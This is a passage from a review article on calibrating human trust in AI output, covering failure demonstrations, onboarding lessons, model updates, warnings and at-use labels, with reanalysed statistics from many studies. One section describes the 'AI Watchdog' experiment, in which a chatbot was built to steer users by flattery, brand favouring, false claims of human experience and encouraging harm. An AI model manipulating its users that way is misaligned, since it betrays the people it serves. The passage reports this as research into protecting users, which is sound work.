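Slow learning of this kind doesn't by itself make early errors count for more than late ones. In the example with 3 errors in 10 answers, someone who took only half of each step would end at about 42% instead of 33%, whether the errors came early or late. But slow learning does prolong the influence of people's initial beliefs, including any they brought from a lesson. Beliefs also affected behaviour. An estimate ten points higher raised by a little under a fifth the odds that a person would let the AI answer.

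First impressions seem to have carried over less in the face experiment. In a second version with 354 people, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in the first session, depending on the group, and 60% of the time for everyone in the second. Between the sessions, the researchers announced that they were updating the model. The model's accuracy in the first session had no significant effect on how much people agreed with it in the second. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear of an update. If so, announcing a new version of a chatbot could erase a bad first impression, and perhaps also the caution from an earlier lesson.

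### Failures picked for a lesson

In all these experiments, people formed their impression from the system's actual record, but in a lesson about errors, the trainer picks the examples. If the office worker sees five chatbot answers in a lesson, three of them wrong, and treats these five answers as typical, the simple formula gives an error rate of 4/7, or 57%.

If the chatbot's true error rate is 1%, the worker will take a long time to unlearn the lesson. When each check takes three minutes, checking is worthwhile as long as the estimated error rate is above 5%. The worker would need 73 right answers in a row to bring the estimate down to 5%, and would spend more than three and a half hours checking them. Without the lesson, the same worker would have needed 18 right answers and 54 minutes. People who revise their estimates only half as fast as the formula implies would need longer.

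The mistake is treating the examples as a random sample. A trainer who wants three failures will find three whether the chatbot errs once in 10 answers or once in 1,000, so the number of examples doesn't indicate the error rate. The worker can learn from them what errors look like, for example that a figure is more likely to be wrong when the supplier is small and obscure. This knowledge improves discrimination between right and wrong answers.

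Nourani and colleagues propose showing new users both right and wrong outputs, so that they don't form their first impression from a few unrepresentative examples. Mixing examples is a good idea, but a lesson that is half failures is just as unrepresentative. The trainer also needs to say how the failures were found. If the worker knows that the trainer checked 300 randomly chosen answers to find these three failures, the formula gives an error rate of about 1.3%.

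Ordinary use, by contrast, tends to make chatbots seem more reliable than they are. If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, 59% of new users will see no error in their first five answers. If it is wrong 1% of the time, 95% will see none. Unless someone intervenes, most new users of a reliable chatbot will therefore form a good first impression of it.

### Who should see failures first

For people who can recognise errors themselves, early failures seem to distort trust more than early successes do if the system is reliable. The trained entomologists who saw correct names first lowered their trust when errors appeared, while those who saw errors first barely raised theirs. This hardly mattered in their case, because the classifier was wrong more often than right and didn't deserve much trust. With a chatbot that is right 99% of the time, the same reaction would leave experts trusting it too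 little. An expert who sees typical answers first can still notice errors later and adjust.

Novices are more likely to trust an AI system too much, so seeing it fail early can help them more, but only if someone points out the failure. The novices in the insect study saw up to 21 wrong names in a row and kept trusting the system. The people in the betting game couldn't judge the answers either, but they reacted strongly to errors because they learned the correct answer after every question. A demonstration for novices therefore has to include the correct answer.

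When checks are as quick as in the spacecraft simulator, the extra caution after an early failure does little harm, even for experts. For most chatbot users, though, it is probably more promising to show a few ordinary right answers first, then some failures with the correct answers beside them, and to state the real error rate, although none of these experiments tested that combination.

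## Showing users a system's failures before they start work

The experiments closest to prebunking show people a system's failures and then measure how they use the system. Some mainly teach people how often it fails. Others teach them which tasks it fails at, and these have somewhat better results, though the evidence is thin.

### Ten demonstrations and a bid

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams of the kind used in project planning. For each attempt, participants saw a sketch of the intended diagram and a prompt that someone had supposedly written for the tool, and earned ten cents for correctly predicting whether the attempt would succeed. One, three or five of the ten attempts failed, depending on the participant's group. Participants then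 saw a summary of the results.

Participants then received new sketches. For each one, they could pay to write a prompt themselves and win $0.50 if the tool drew the diagram correctly. They bid the most they would pay, and the computer picked a random price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance to win is worth to them. Participants learned how their own prompts had turned out only at the end of the study, so their bids reflect the demonstrations and not later experience.

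| Failures in ten attempts | Expected reward if that rate carried over | Mean bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

More failures led to lower bids, and both steps were statistically significant. But bids fell by only 6 cents while the expected reward fell by 20, so people reacted less than a third as strongly as someone who took the demonstrations at face value and cared only about the average payoff.

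People can have good reasons to bid differently from such a person. Many people dislike gambles and pay less for them than their average payout. Writing a prompt takes effort, and people may have doubted their own prompts as much as they doubted the tool. The researchers also capped bids somewhere below $0.50, and a low cap would have limited bids mainly in the group that saw one failure.

Earlier beliefs about AI probably mattered too. The simple formula from the previous section starts from two imaginary answers and gives a fall in bids of about 17 cents. It gives a fall of only 6 cents if the starting belief carries as much weight as about 23 earlier attempts. Many people who have used chatbots for years may well hold beliefs that firm, and ten demonstrations won't change them much.

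Participants bid 18 cents below the expected reward for the best tool, the largest gap, and 4 cents below it for the worst. If dislike of gambling doesn't explain this, the participants underused a good tool more than they overused a bad one. The experiment had no group without demonstrations, so it can't show whether watching them made people more or less willing to use the tool.

In each group, the failures fell on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex ones for others. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more, because a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. Mean bids were $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, not a significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five failures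 on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing between whether a tool's failures match people's expectations and how clearly people can see where it fails. A calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's, since it excels at arithmetic and is useless at language, but everyone knows what to use it for. Both patterns in the experiment were easy to spot because the demonstrations ran from simple to complex diagrams or the reverse. Failures scattered at random might have put people off more. The average bids can't show whether participants used the pattern to bid more for the kind of diagram the tool had drawn well.

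### A debugging exercise

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a more demanding lesson, with a discouraging result. The study asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Participants first decided for themselves, then saw an AI system's verdict, with the words that had influenced it most highlighted, and made a final decision. The reviews came in two batches of ten, and the AI was right about eight in each.

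Between the batches, when participants already had some experience of the AI, three groups did a debugging exercise with eight more reviews. They corrected misleading highlights, said whether the AI's verdict was right, and then were told the correct answer and which highlights they had missed. Four of the eight verdicts were wrong. One group saw the right verdicts first, another saw the wrong ones first, and the third saw all eight in random order. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

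| | All exercise groups, before | After | Wrong verdicts first, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's verdict when it was right and they had been wrong | 38% | 30% | 43% | 29% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% | 59% | 61% |

After the exercise, people followed right advice less often and were no better at resisting wrong advice. Even beforehand, they had hardly told the two apart. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they gave up their own answer in 38% of cases before the exercise and 30% after. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they gave it up in 36% of cases before and 39% after. These figures are rough because each batch contained only two wrong verdicts.

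He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people rely on it too little. The first impressions discussed in the previous section make that plausible, but this experiment provides little support for it. The order of the examples made no significant difference, and the change in reliance between batches did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the control group, which had no exercise. Some of the decline may be due to fatigue, since participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the study. A harder second batch is unlikely to explain it, because the researchers randomised which batch came first.

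The exercise was also poorly suited to these users. They thought the AI had been right about six times out of ten in the first batch, when it had been right eight times. An exercise in which four of the eight verdicts were wrong was unlikely to correct that underestimate. Because He and colleagues chose at random which verdicts would be wrong, participants also had little opportunity to learn what kind of review the AI misjudged.

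### How often and where

The demonstrations and the debugging exercise gave people a sense of how often the system fails. Suppose the office worker asks a chatbot for 100 revenue figures and ten are wrong, eight among the 20 figures for small private suppliers and two among the 80 for large ones. A worker who knows only that 10% are wrong should still check everything, which takes 300 minutes. A worker who knows that most of the errors are in the small-supplier figures can check only those 20, which takes 60 minutes. Correcting the two missed errors takes another 120, for a total of 180.

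Knowing the error rate therefore changes only response bias, while knowing the pattern improves discrimination. A worker who flags every figure from a small supplier catches eight of the ten wrong figures and flags 12 of the 90 right ones, a d′ of about 2. The error rate still helps people decide whether checking is worthwhile. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a theoretical paper, leaves open whether simply stating the rate teaches people anything more, and predicts that novices will gain little from errors that nobody explains.

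### Describing the pattern

Users can see descriptions of an AI's failures while they work. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this with 225 people, who labelled either hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. For each task, one group worked alone, a second had an AI described as 90% accurate, and a third had the same AI with descriptions of its weak spots. The simulated AI was right about 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 items from two weak categories, such as two similar species of woodpecker. On those ten items, the third group saw a note such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

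On reviews and birds, people given the AI with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone, while the AI without descriptions made no significant difference. On satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate without help, and neither version improved on that. But in none of the tasks were people with the descriptions significantly more accurate overall than people given the AI without them, so the evidence that the descriptions themselves helped is weaker than it looks.

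The notes helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart without help, but the AI's wrong labels misled them, and the note prevented this. On reviews, the notes didn't significantly improve accuracy on the weak items. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time, people can be right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. Participants apparently didn't realize this. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the notes didn't make clear enough what to do, so a lesson about AI errors probably needs to state the right response as well as the weakness.

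The researchers also report that people with descriptions relied on the AI more for items without a note, rather than distrusting it in general. This extra reliance was sensible here because the AI was right about 95% of those items, but it would be harmful if the list of weaknesses were incomplete.

### Onboarding with examples

Teaching users the pattern of a system's failures in advance is closer to prebunking. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people worked through nine examples chosen to show when an AI was better or worse than they were. For each one, they answered or deferred to the AI, saw the correct answer, looked at two similar examples, and wrote their own rule for such cases. Only half of the participants described the patterns accurately, and that half later performed significantly better than the rest. More attentive people may simply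 have been better at both describing the patterns and doing the later task, but the result suggests that many people won't work out the pattern from well-chosen examples alone.

The same research group therefore gave users the rules in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023). An algorithm found groups of similar cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group, for example as images of clear, uncongested highways at night. In each lesson, users tried one case from a group and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then read the group's description, advice to use or ignore the AI, and how accurate people and the AI each were on such cases. At the end, users repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

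In the main experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, with about 50 people in each condition. Those who had taken the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who had the AI but no lessons. The AI alone scored 79.0% and people alone 78.5%. Everyone had read a card giving the AI's accuracy overall and for a few categories, so the lessons helped more than those figures alone. People had been using the AI too little, and the lessons raised their use of it from 16.5% of images to 25.5%.

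A simpler course with examples and feedback but no descriptions led to 80.4% accuracy, not significantly better than no lessons. This fits the idea that descriptions help, but the simpler course also used different groups of cases. Oddly, people who took the full lessons and then saw the advice again beside each image reached only 79.9%.

The lessons didn't work when the system was a language model. People who answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, were right 74.4% of the time with lessons and 75.0% without. Mozannar and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already warned people about some errors. People working alone were right only 53% of the time, compared with 73% for the model, so someone who correctly suspected an answer was wrong may still not have known a better one.

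### Predicting a language model's failures

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people only whether they would use the AI for a question, not what the answer was. They reused the questions and automatically written descriptions from the failed experiment. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, made their choices before and after learning the model's strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average gain was large (d = 0.88).

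This suggests the earlier lessons may have taught people something their exam answers couldn't show. The office worker only needs to know when to open the annual report, not the right revenue figure, so predicting failures is the more relevant skill. But everyone saw the same questions twice and there was no control group, so part of the gain may have come from having more time to think about them.

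The average also hides large differences between subjects. The next table shows the share of correct predictions.

| Subject of the question | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that fit none of the taught weaknesses | 0% | 63% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

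Stringham and colleagues think people did worse on some subjects because they applied descriptions of weaknesses that didn't really fit. A lesson about one kind of error can thus make judgment worse on questions that only resemble it. People did better on questions that fit none of the weaknesses, perhaps because they inferred that the model could handle questions the lesson didn't cover. Cabrera's participants similarly relied more on the AI where there was no note.

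The researchers also propose two measures for choosing which weaknesses to teach. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit a pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right answers among questions that fit the pattern. "Complex problems" might cover most errors but also include many questions the model answers correctly, so the label would be of little use. The researchers chose patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning at least one answer in three is wrong. For the office worker, for whom checking is worthwhile at a 5% chance of error, a ratio of about 0.05 would be enough.

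### When the model changes

Lessons about where a system fails go out of date when the system changes. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it with elderly patients. Its developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors and may make the wrong decision for some elderly patients.

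Bansal and colleagues studied the problem with a game in which an AI labelled objects as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the computer work out the true label for no reward. The AI was right 80% of the time at first, and its errors followed a rule, such as failing on blue squares. Players saw the result of every round, so they could gradually learn the rule. After 75 of the 150 rounds, some players received an updated AI that was right 85% of the time.

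The next table shows how much a player's earnings depend on knowing where the errors are. It gives the average earnings per round for three kinds of player, calculated from the rules of the game. It assumes the worst case, in which all of the updated AI's errors fall outside the old pattern.

| Player's policy | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every label | 0 cents | 1.0 cents |
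| Reject labels that fit the old pattern | 3.2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Reject labels that fit the new pattern | – | 3.4 cents |

Before the AI is updated, knowing the pattern of its errors adds 3.2 cents a round to a player's earnings, while knowing only the error rate adds nothing. After the update, a player who follows the outdated pattern earns less than one who knows no pattern, even though the AI has improved.

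In the experiment, players whose update introduced new kinds of error did worse than players who received no update, until they learned the new pattern. An update that only removed errors improved results. The players could recover because they got feedback after every round. Without such feedback, an office worker who has learned to check only small suppliers may not notice when the system starts making errors on large ones.

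New errors are common when developers retrain a model. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, then retrained them on 25 times as much data. All the models became more accurate, but the new versions were right on only 40% to 76% of the cases the old versions had got right. Penalising new errors during training made them less common, and small penalties reduced accuracy only slightly.

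More recently, Stringham and colleagues studied language models' answers to a set of school maths problems. They found five skills at which GPT-3.5 was wrong at least a third of the time, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a later and better model that is itself now old, they found only one such skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. A user who had learned GPT-3.5's weaknesses would waste effort on some tasks that GPT-4o does well. Even a user who had perfectly learned GPT-4o's one weak skill would have no warning of almost 90% of its errors. A lower threshold or other ways of grouping the problems might reveal more patterns, but they would be subtler and harder to remember.

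How users react to an update is less clear. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. It suggests that a new model may lead people to start exploring again, but it compared how varied their expressions were, not whether they checked the answers. In contrast, *Rel-A.I* (2024) cites the betting game from the previous section and a similar study, in which people kept making poor reliance decisions after the system stopped being overconfident. So people may try new prompts after an update but keep their old beliefs about which answers to trust.

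Cabrera and colleagues propose releasing new descriptions of a system's weaknesses with every update. Someone would have to test each version for both old and new errors. The repeated descriptions might also help people remember the lesson, since the prebunking videos suggest that it could fade within weeks without repetition. The experiments on demonstrations and descriptions all tested people in the same session, so they did not measure how long the effect lasts.

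## Warnings that an AI may be wrong

Unlike a lesson about a system's weak spots, a general warning that AI can be wrong doesn't go out of date when the system changes. It is also very easy to show. But because it applies equally to every answer, it can help only if it makes people examine each answer more closely and they can then spot the errors.

Most people already think that AI sometimes makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, report that 70% of 1,503 Americans surveyed in May 2025 thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking its output said they did so at least some of the time. Respondents disliked general warnings and preferred advice to check the results.

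### Discrediting AI in advance

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans that tested whether a longer warning would have more effect. Most participants read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article, with some editing by the researchers, and most readers saw ChatGPT named as the author. Participants then rated their agreement with seven statements about such policies and answered eight questions about their trust in AI-generated information. Control groups read a text that didn't argue for the theory.

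In the first experiment, one group read the article after a 174-word inoculation explaining that AI systems pick up human biases from their training data and can't tell accurate information from inaccurate. Another group saw ChatGPT's disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

The second experiment used a longer, 301-word inoculation, which warned that AI can invent statistics, quotes and studies and attach them to real or fake experts. The new article contained such inventions, including a fictitious professor who had supposedly found that tax incentives raised innovation by 30%. Some participants also read a 77-word debunking after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory.

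The next table shows, in standard deviations, how far the article moved readers' views compared with the control group. The figures are calculated from the reported test statistics.

| What people read | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Article only | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Article and disclaimer | 0.58 | – |
| Inoculation and article | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Article and debunking | – | 0.48 |
| Inoculation, article and debunking | – | 0.20 |

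The inoculation lowered trust in AI-generated information by about 0.4 standard deviations in both experiments, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence in either. The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust or influence. Debunking reduced the article's influence, but only the group that received both inoculation and debunking was statistically indistinguishable from the control group. Spearing and colleagues say the combination eliminated the influence, which slightly overstates the result because the remaining effect of 0.20 could well be real.

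The evidence that debunking works better than inoculation is also weak. In the second experiment, the inoculation's effect just missed significance (p = 0.07), and the difference between the two treatments was far from significant (p = 0.41). Averaged over both experiments, the inoculation reduced the article's influence by about 0.16 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so it may have given readers a little protection. There is little sign that either treatment's effect depends on the other. Separately, they reduced the influence by 0.25 and 0.37, which add up to roughly the 0.65 reduction from using both.

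Even so, these experiments are the clearest case of a warning that lowered trust without protecting readers, because the researchers measured both effects in the same people. If they had measured only trust, the inoculation would have looked like a success. Some of the drop in trust may just be people repeating what they had read a few minutes earlier. But even someone who really distrusts ChatGPT still has to work out what is wrong with an argument about taxes, and Spearing and colleagues suspect that readers knew too little economics to do so. The office worker would have the same problem with a revenue figure and no annual report to check it against.

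Debunking gave readers some of the knowledge they lacked, but it is of limited use with a chatbot because somebody first has to find out which answer is wrong, and could then simply correct it. None of the inoculated readers saw an accurate article by ChatGPT, so the experiments can't show whether they would have rejected accurate information too.

### Warnings about a biased assistant

Warnings worked better in a task where people could see the right answer for themselves. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments at the University of Deusto in Spain, in which 616 people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. An AI system recommended a diagnosis for the first 60 pictures. It was correct on 50 of them and wrong on all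 ten in which one particular colour had a narrow majority of 60% to 40%. People then diagnosed 25 more pictures without the AI.

In the first experiment, one group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments tested a general message that AI systems can be wrong or biased. The third experiment added a group that read the message but worked without AI throughout. The table shows how often people misdiagnosed the type of picture the AI got wrong.

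| Experiment | Group | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No information | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, no AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, the warned groups made clearly fewer of these errors and rejected hardly any more good advice. On pictures with an equally narrow majority of the other colour, where the AI was right, people told that 20% of its advice was wrong made errors 7% of the time, compared with 5% for those told nothing. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 2.6 with this information and 2.2 without it. The second experiment shows a similar gain, from 2.1 to 2.5, so these warnings seem to have helped people tell good advice from bad.

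The third experiment repeated the second. While the AI was on, the warning made no significant difference, and d′ was no higher with it than without. People with the AI misdiagnosed about a third of the pictures it got wrong, whether or not they had read the warning, while people without AI misdiagnosed 4% of them. Together, the two experiments with the general warning suggest that it prevented about nine errors per 100 pictures the AI got wrong, with a margin of error of about seven.

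Vicente and Matute emphasise the phase after the AI was turned off. In the third experiment, unwarned people still made significantly more errors in this phase than people who had never had AI, while warned people did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from adopting the AI's bias. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this comparison doesn't establish that conclusion. It may well be right, since the nine-point gap between the groups is in the same direction as in the other two experiments.

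The paper also recommends stating how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. The "20% wrong" group made the fewest errors, but not significantly fewer than the "80% correct" group. A company probably does more good by publishing either figure than by publishing neither.

People who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, so being unaware of its errors doesn't fully explain why people followed its bad advice. The warning may therefore have helped by making people look at the cells before accepting the label above them. A second look was enough to catch an error in this task, but rereading the article would not have shown the economics readers that the professor didn't exist.

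### Labels on chatbot answers

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a warning on chatbot answers. Unlike Spearing and colleagues, they showed the warned group true answers as well as false ones. They had GPT-3.5 answer general knowledge questions correctly and then write two false versions of each answer, one subtle and one blatant. For example, when the correct answer was white, the subtle version said pale violet and the blatant one said brilliant neon green. Each of the 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half saw a label with every answer warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

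| | True answers | Subtly false answers | Blatantly false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Label | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

Belief in the true answers did not fall. The reported statistics rule out a drop of more than about 0.08 points, which is smaller than the drop for either kind of false answer. This is good evidence against blanket distrust, but the same pattern could appear if people became both stricter and more extreme in their ratings. Excluding that would require an analysis with ROC curves.

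The gain was small, however. People recognised 32% of the subtly false answers as inaccurate with the label and 25% without it. They also clicked "like" and "share" on false answers about as often as before. Two-thirds of the answers were false, so the label was justified far more often than it would be on a chatbot that is right 99% of the time. Everyone also had to rate every answer for accuracy, which gave even people without the label a reason to think about it. Users who aren't already thinking about accuracy might benefit more from a label, or might not notice it.

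*To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) measured how people used AI advice instead of how they rated it. The researchers gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the LSAT (the American law school entrance test) and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be good or bad, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. For another, the researchers highlighted in red the words to which the model had assigned the lowest probability when generating them.

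The next table covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. In the jar task, good advice is advice closer to the truth than the person's own estimate, and following advice means moving more than halfway towards it. The d′ values are calculated from the reported rates.

| Task | Version | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
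| | Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| | Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Jars | Plain advice | 80% | 61% | 0.56 |
| | Disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 |
| | Highlighting | 80% | 58% | 0.64 |

The disclaimer improved discrimination (d′) on the logic questions. On the jars, d′ stayed the same and people became slightly less willing to follow any advice, the pattern expected from mild blanket distrust. This may be because people can reread a logic question and test the AI's argument against it, but can't count the beans at the back of a jar. That explanation would fit the difference between the tissue pictures and the economics article.

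The result for the logic questions may also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues compared three interventions with plain advice on this measure, using several definitions of reliance, and only one of the 12 comparisons was significant (p = 0.04). People given the disclaimer did not get significantly more logic questions right in the end. The researchers expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as users get used to it, and suggest that it may suit new or occasional users best. Participants in their experiment saw at most four pieces of advice.

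### Scepticism, checking and reliance

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline or a hospital. Its distinction between scepticism, verification and reliance makes the mixed results above easier to understand. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, which can succeed or fail. Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision. A warning mainly affects scepticism, but reliance is what matters to the user, and the process can fail at any point between the two.

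People who know that an AI may be wrong often still don't check its work. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners made charts with ChatGPT, and eight voiced doubts about its work. One thought it could "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong". They still rarely checked the charts. A warning would have told these people something they had already worked out. They would also have needed a reason to check the charts, or an easier way to do it.

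Checking doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined how people search for information with a chatbot. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to end up with the right answer, but the number of other web pages people opened did not predict whether they found it. People can open a source and still miss the error, as the Berlin students did when they opened every reading but followed the false diagnosis. The 2026 study's findings are correlations, and people may open more pages when a question is harder, which could hide a benefit of checking.

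Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few directly measured scepticism or verification. So when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. The right remedy depends on which of these happened. If people don't check because it takes too long, a link to the source should help more than a sterner warning. In the studies reviewed, source citations tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

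General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial in the review, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail. They cite the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, but it provided only weak evidence that the notes themselves helped.

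Organisations may post a disclaimer for other reasons, such as limiting their liability, but it may not achieve that. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### Cues at the moment of use

Unlike a general warning, one that appears only beside suspicious content can distinguish some answers from others. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tried this with 140 of the firm's research staff, according to Fortune (2024). The staff used ChatGPT's output to write two executive summaries about companies within 70 hours. Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, describes the coloured labels they saw: orange marked statements that might be untrue, purple marked text that matched the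 prompt and the firm's or public data, and blue listed things from the prompt that the output had left out.

One group saw all three kinds of label, one saw two and one saw none. The group with two kinds looked through the text more carefully and caught more errors and omissions than the group with none. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that accuracy rose without a significant increase in time. The published accounts don't give the size of the gain or the number of correct statements that people removed. Fortune calls the tool hypothetical, and a real one might put its orange labels in the wrong places more often.

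The quality of the labels matters a great deal. Bo and colleagues' red highlighting also pointed to particular words, but it was based on the probability the model had assigned to each word, which is a poor guide to whether an argument is sound. On the logic questions, the highlighting made people follow less of the AI's advice, both good and bad, and lowered their opinion of how accurate and helpful the AI was.

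*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared warnings given before a conversation with warnings given during it. In the study, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them ten times by flattering them, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, raising topics they hadn't asked about or encouraging something harmful. Two groups read a briefing on these five tactics beforehand, and one also wrote an example of a manipulative message, as in active inoculation. Two other groups saw an animated dog bark and a short prompt to think again whenever a separate AI model detected a tactic. One of these groups could dismiss the prompt, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

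| Group (30 people each) | Steered suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Prompt that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Prompt that required a reply | 63.0% |

Only the prompt that people could dismiss had a statistically significant effect. In one decision, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the unwarned group chose it, compared with 13% of the group that saw this prompt.

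The difference between the dismissible prompt and the briefings was about six percentage points, well within chance for groups of this size, so the study doesn't show that a warning at the right moment is better than prebunking. Prebunking probably worked too. The two briefed groups combined followed suggestions about 12 percentage points less often than the unwarned group, with a margin of error of about eight points, though the researchers had not planned to combine them. Having to write a reply did not help, and may have annoyed people more than it made them think.

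People also resisted the tactics without reporting them. They could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and no warning changed this significantly. The prebunking videos, by contrast, had larger effects on recognising a technique than on what people would do about it. It is less certain that the warned groups judged the suggestions better. For eight of the ten tactics, people either accepted or declined what the chatbot proposed, and a suggestion that follows a compliment can still be a good one. The warned groups may have accepted fewer suggestions partly because they were more reluctant in general.

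In the group that could dismiss its prompts, the dog missed on average about 1.3 of the ten planned tactics and raised about four false alarms on the other 18 messages. Its alarms were almost four times as common on manipulative messages as on the rest, which makes them much more informative than a disclaimer on every message. But if an alarm for factual errors were equally good, and the office worker's chatbot were wrong 1% of the time, an answer that set off the alarm would have just under a 4% chance of being wrong. That is still below the 5% at which a three-minute check becomes worthwhile. The worker would get about 23 alarms per 100 answers, nearly all of them false, and would probably soon learn to dismiss them. The Watchdog study lasted 30 to 40 minutes, which is too short to tell how quickly that happens.

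## School lessons on how chatbots fail

A school lesson allows more time to explain how chatbots fail than a label or a short briefing does. Two studies tested such lessons on pupils, and their results seem to conflict. In Estonia, pupils who read a short text about ChatGPT's limits rejected more of its right answers and were not significantly better at resisting wrong ones. In France, pupils who attended a two-hour workshop were less willing to use poor prompts, and asked more follow-up questions when they did use them.

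### A four-minute text in Estonia

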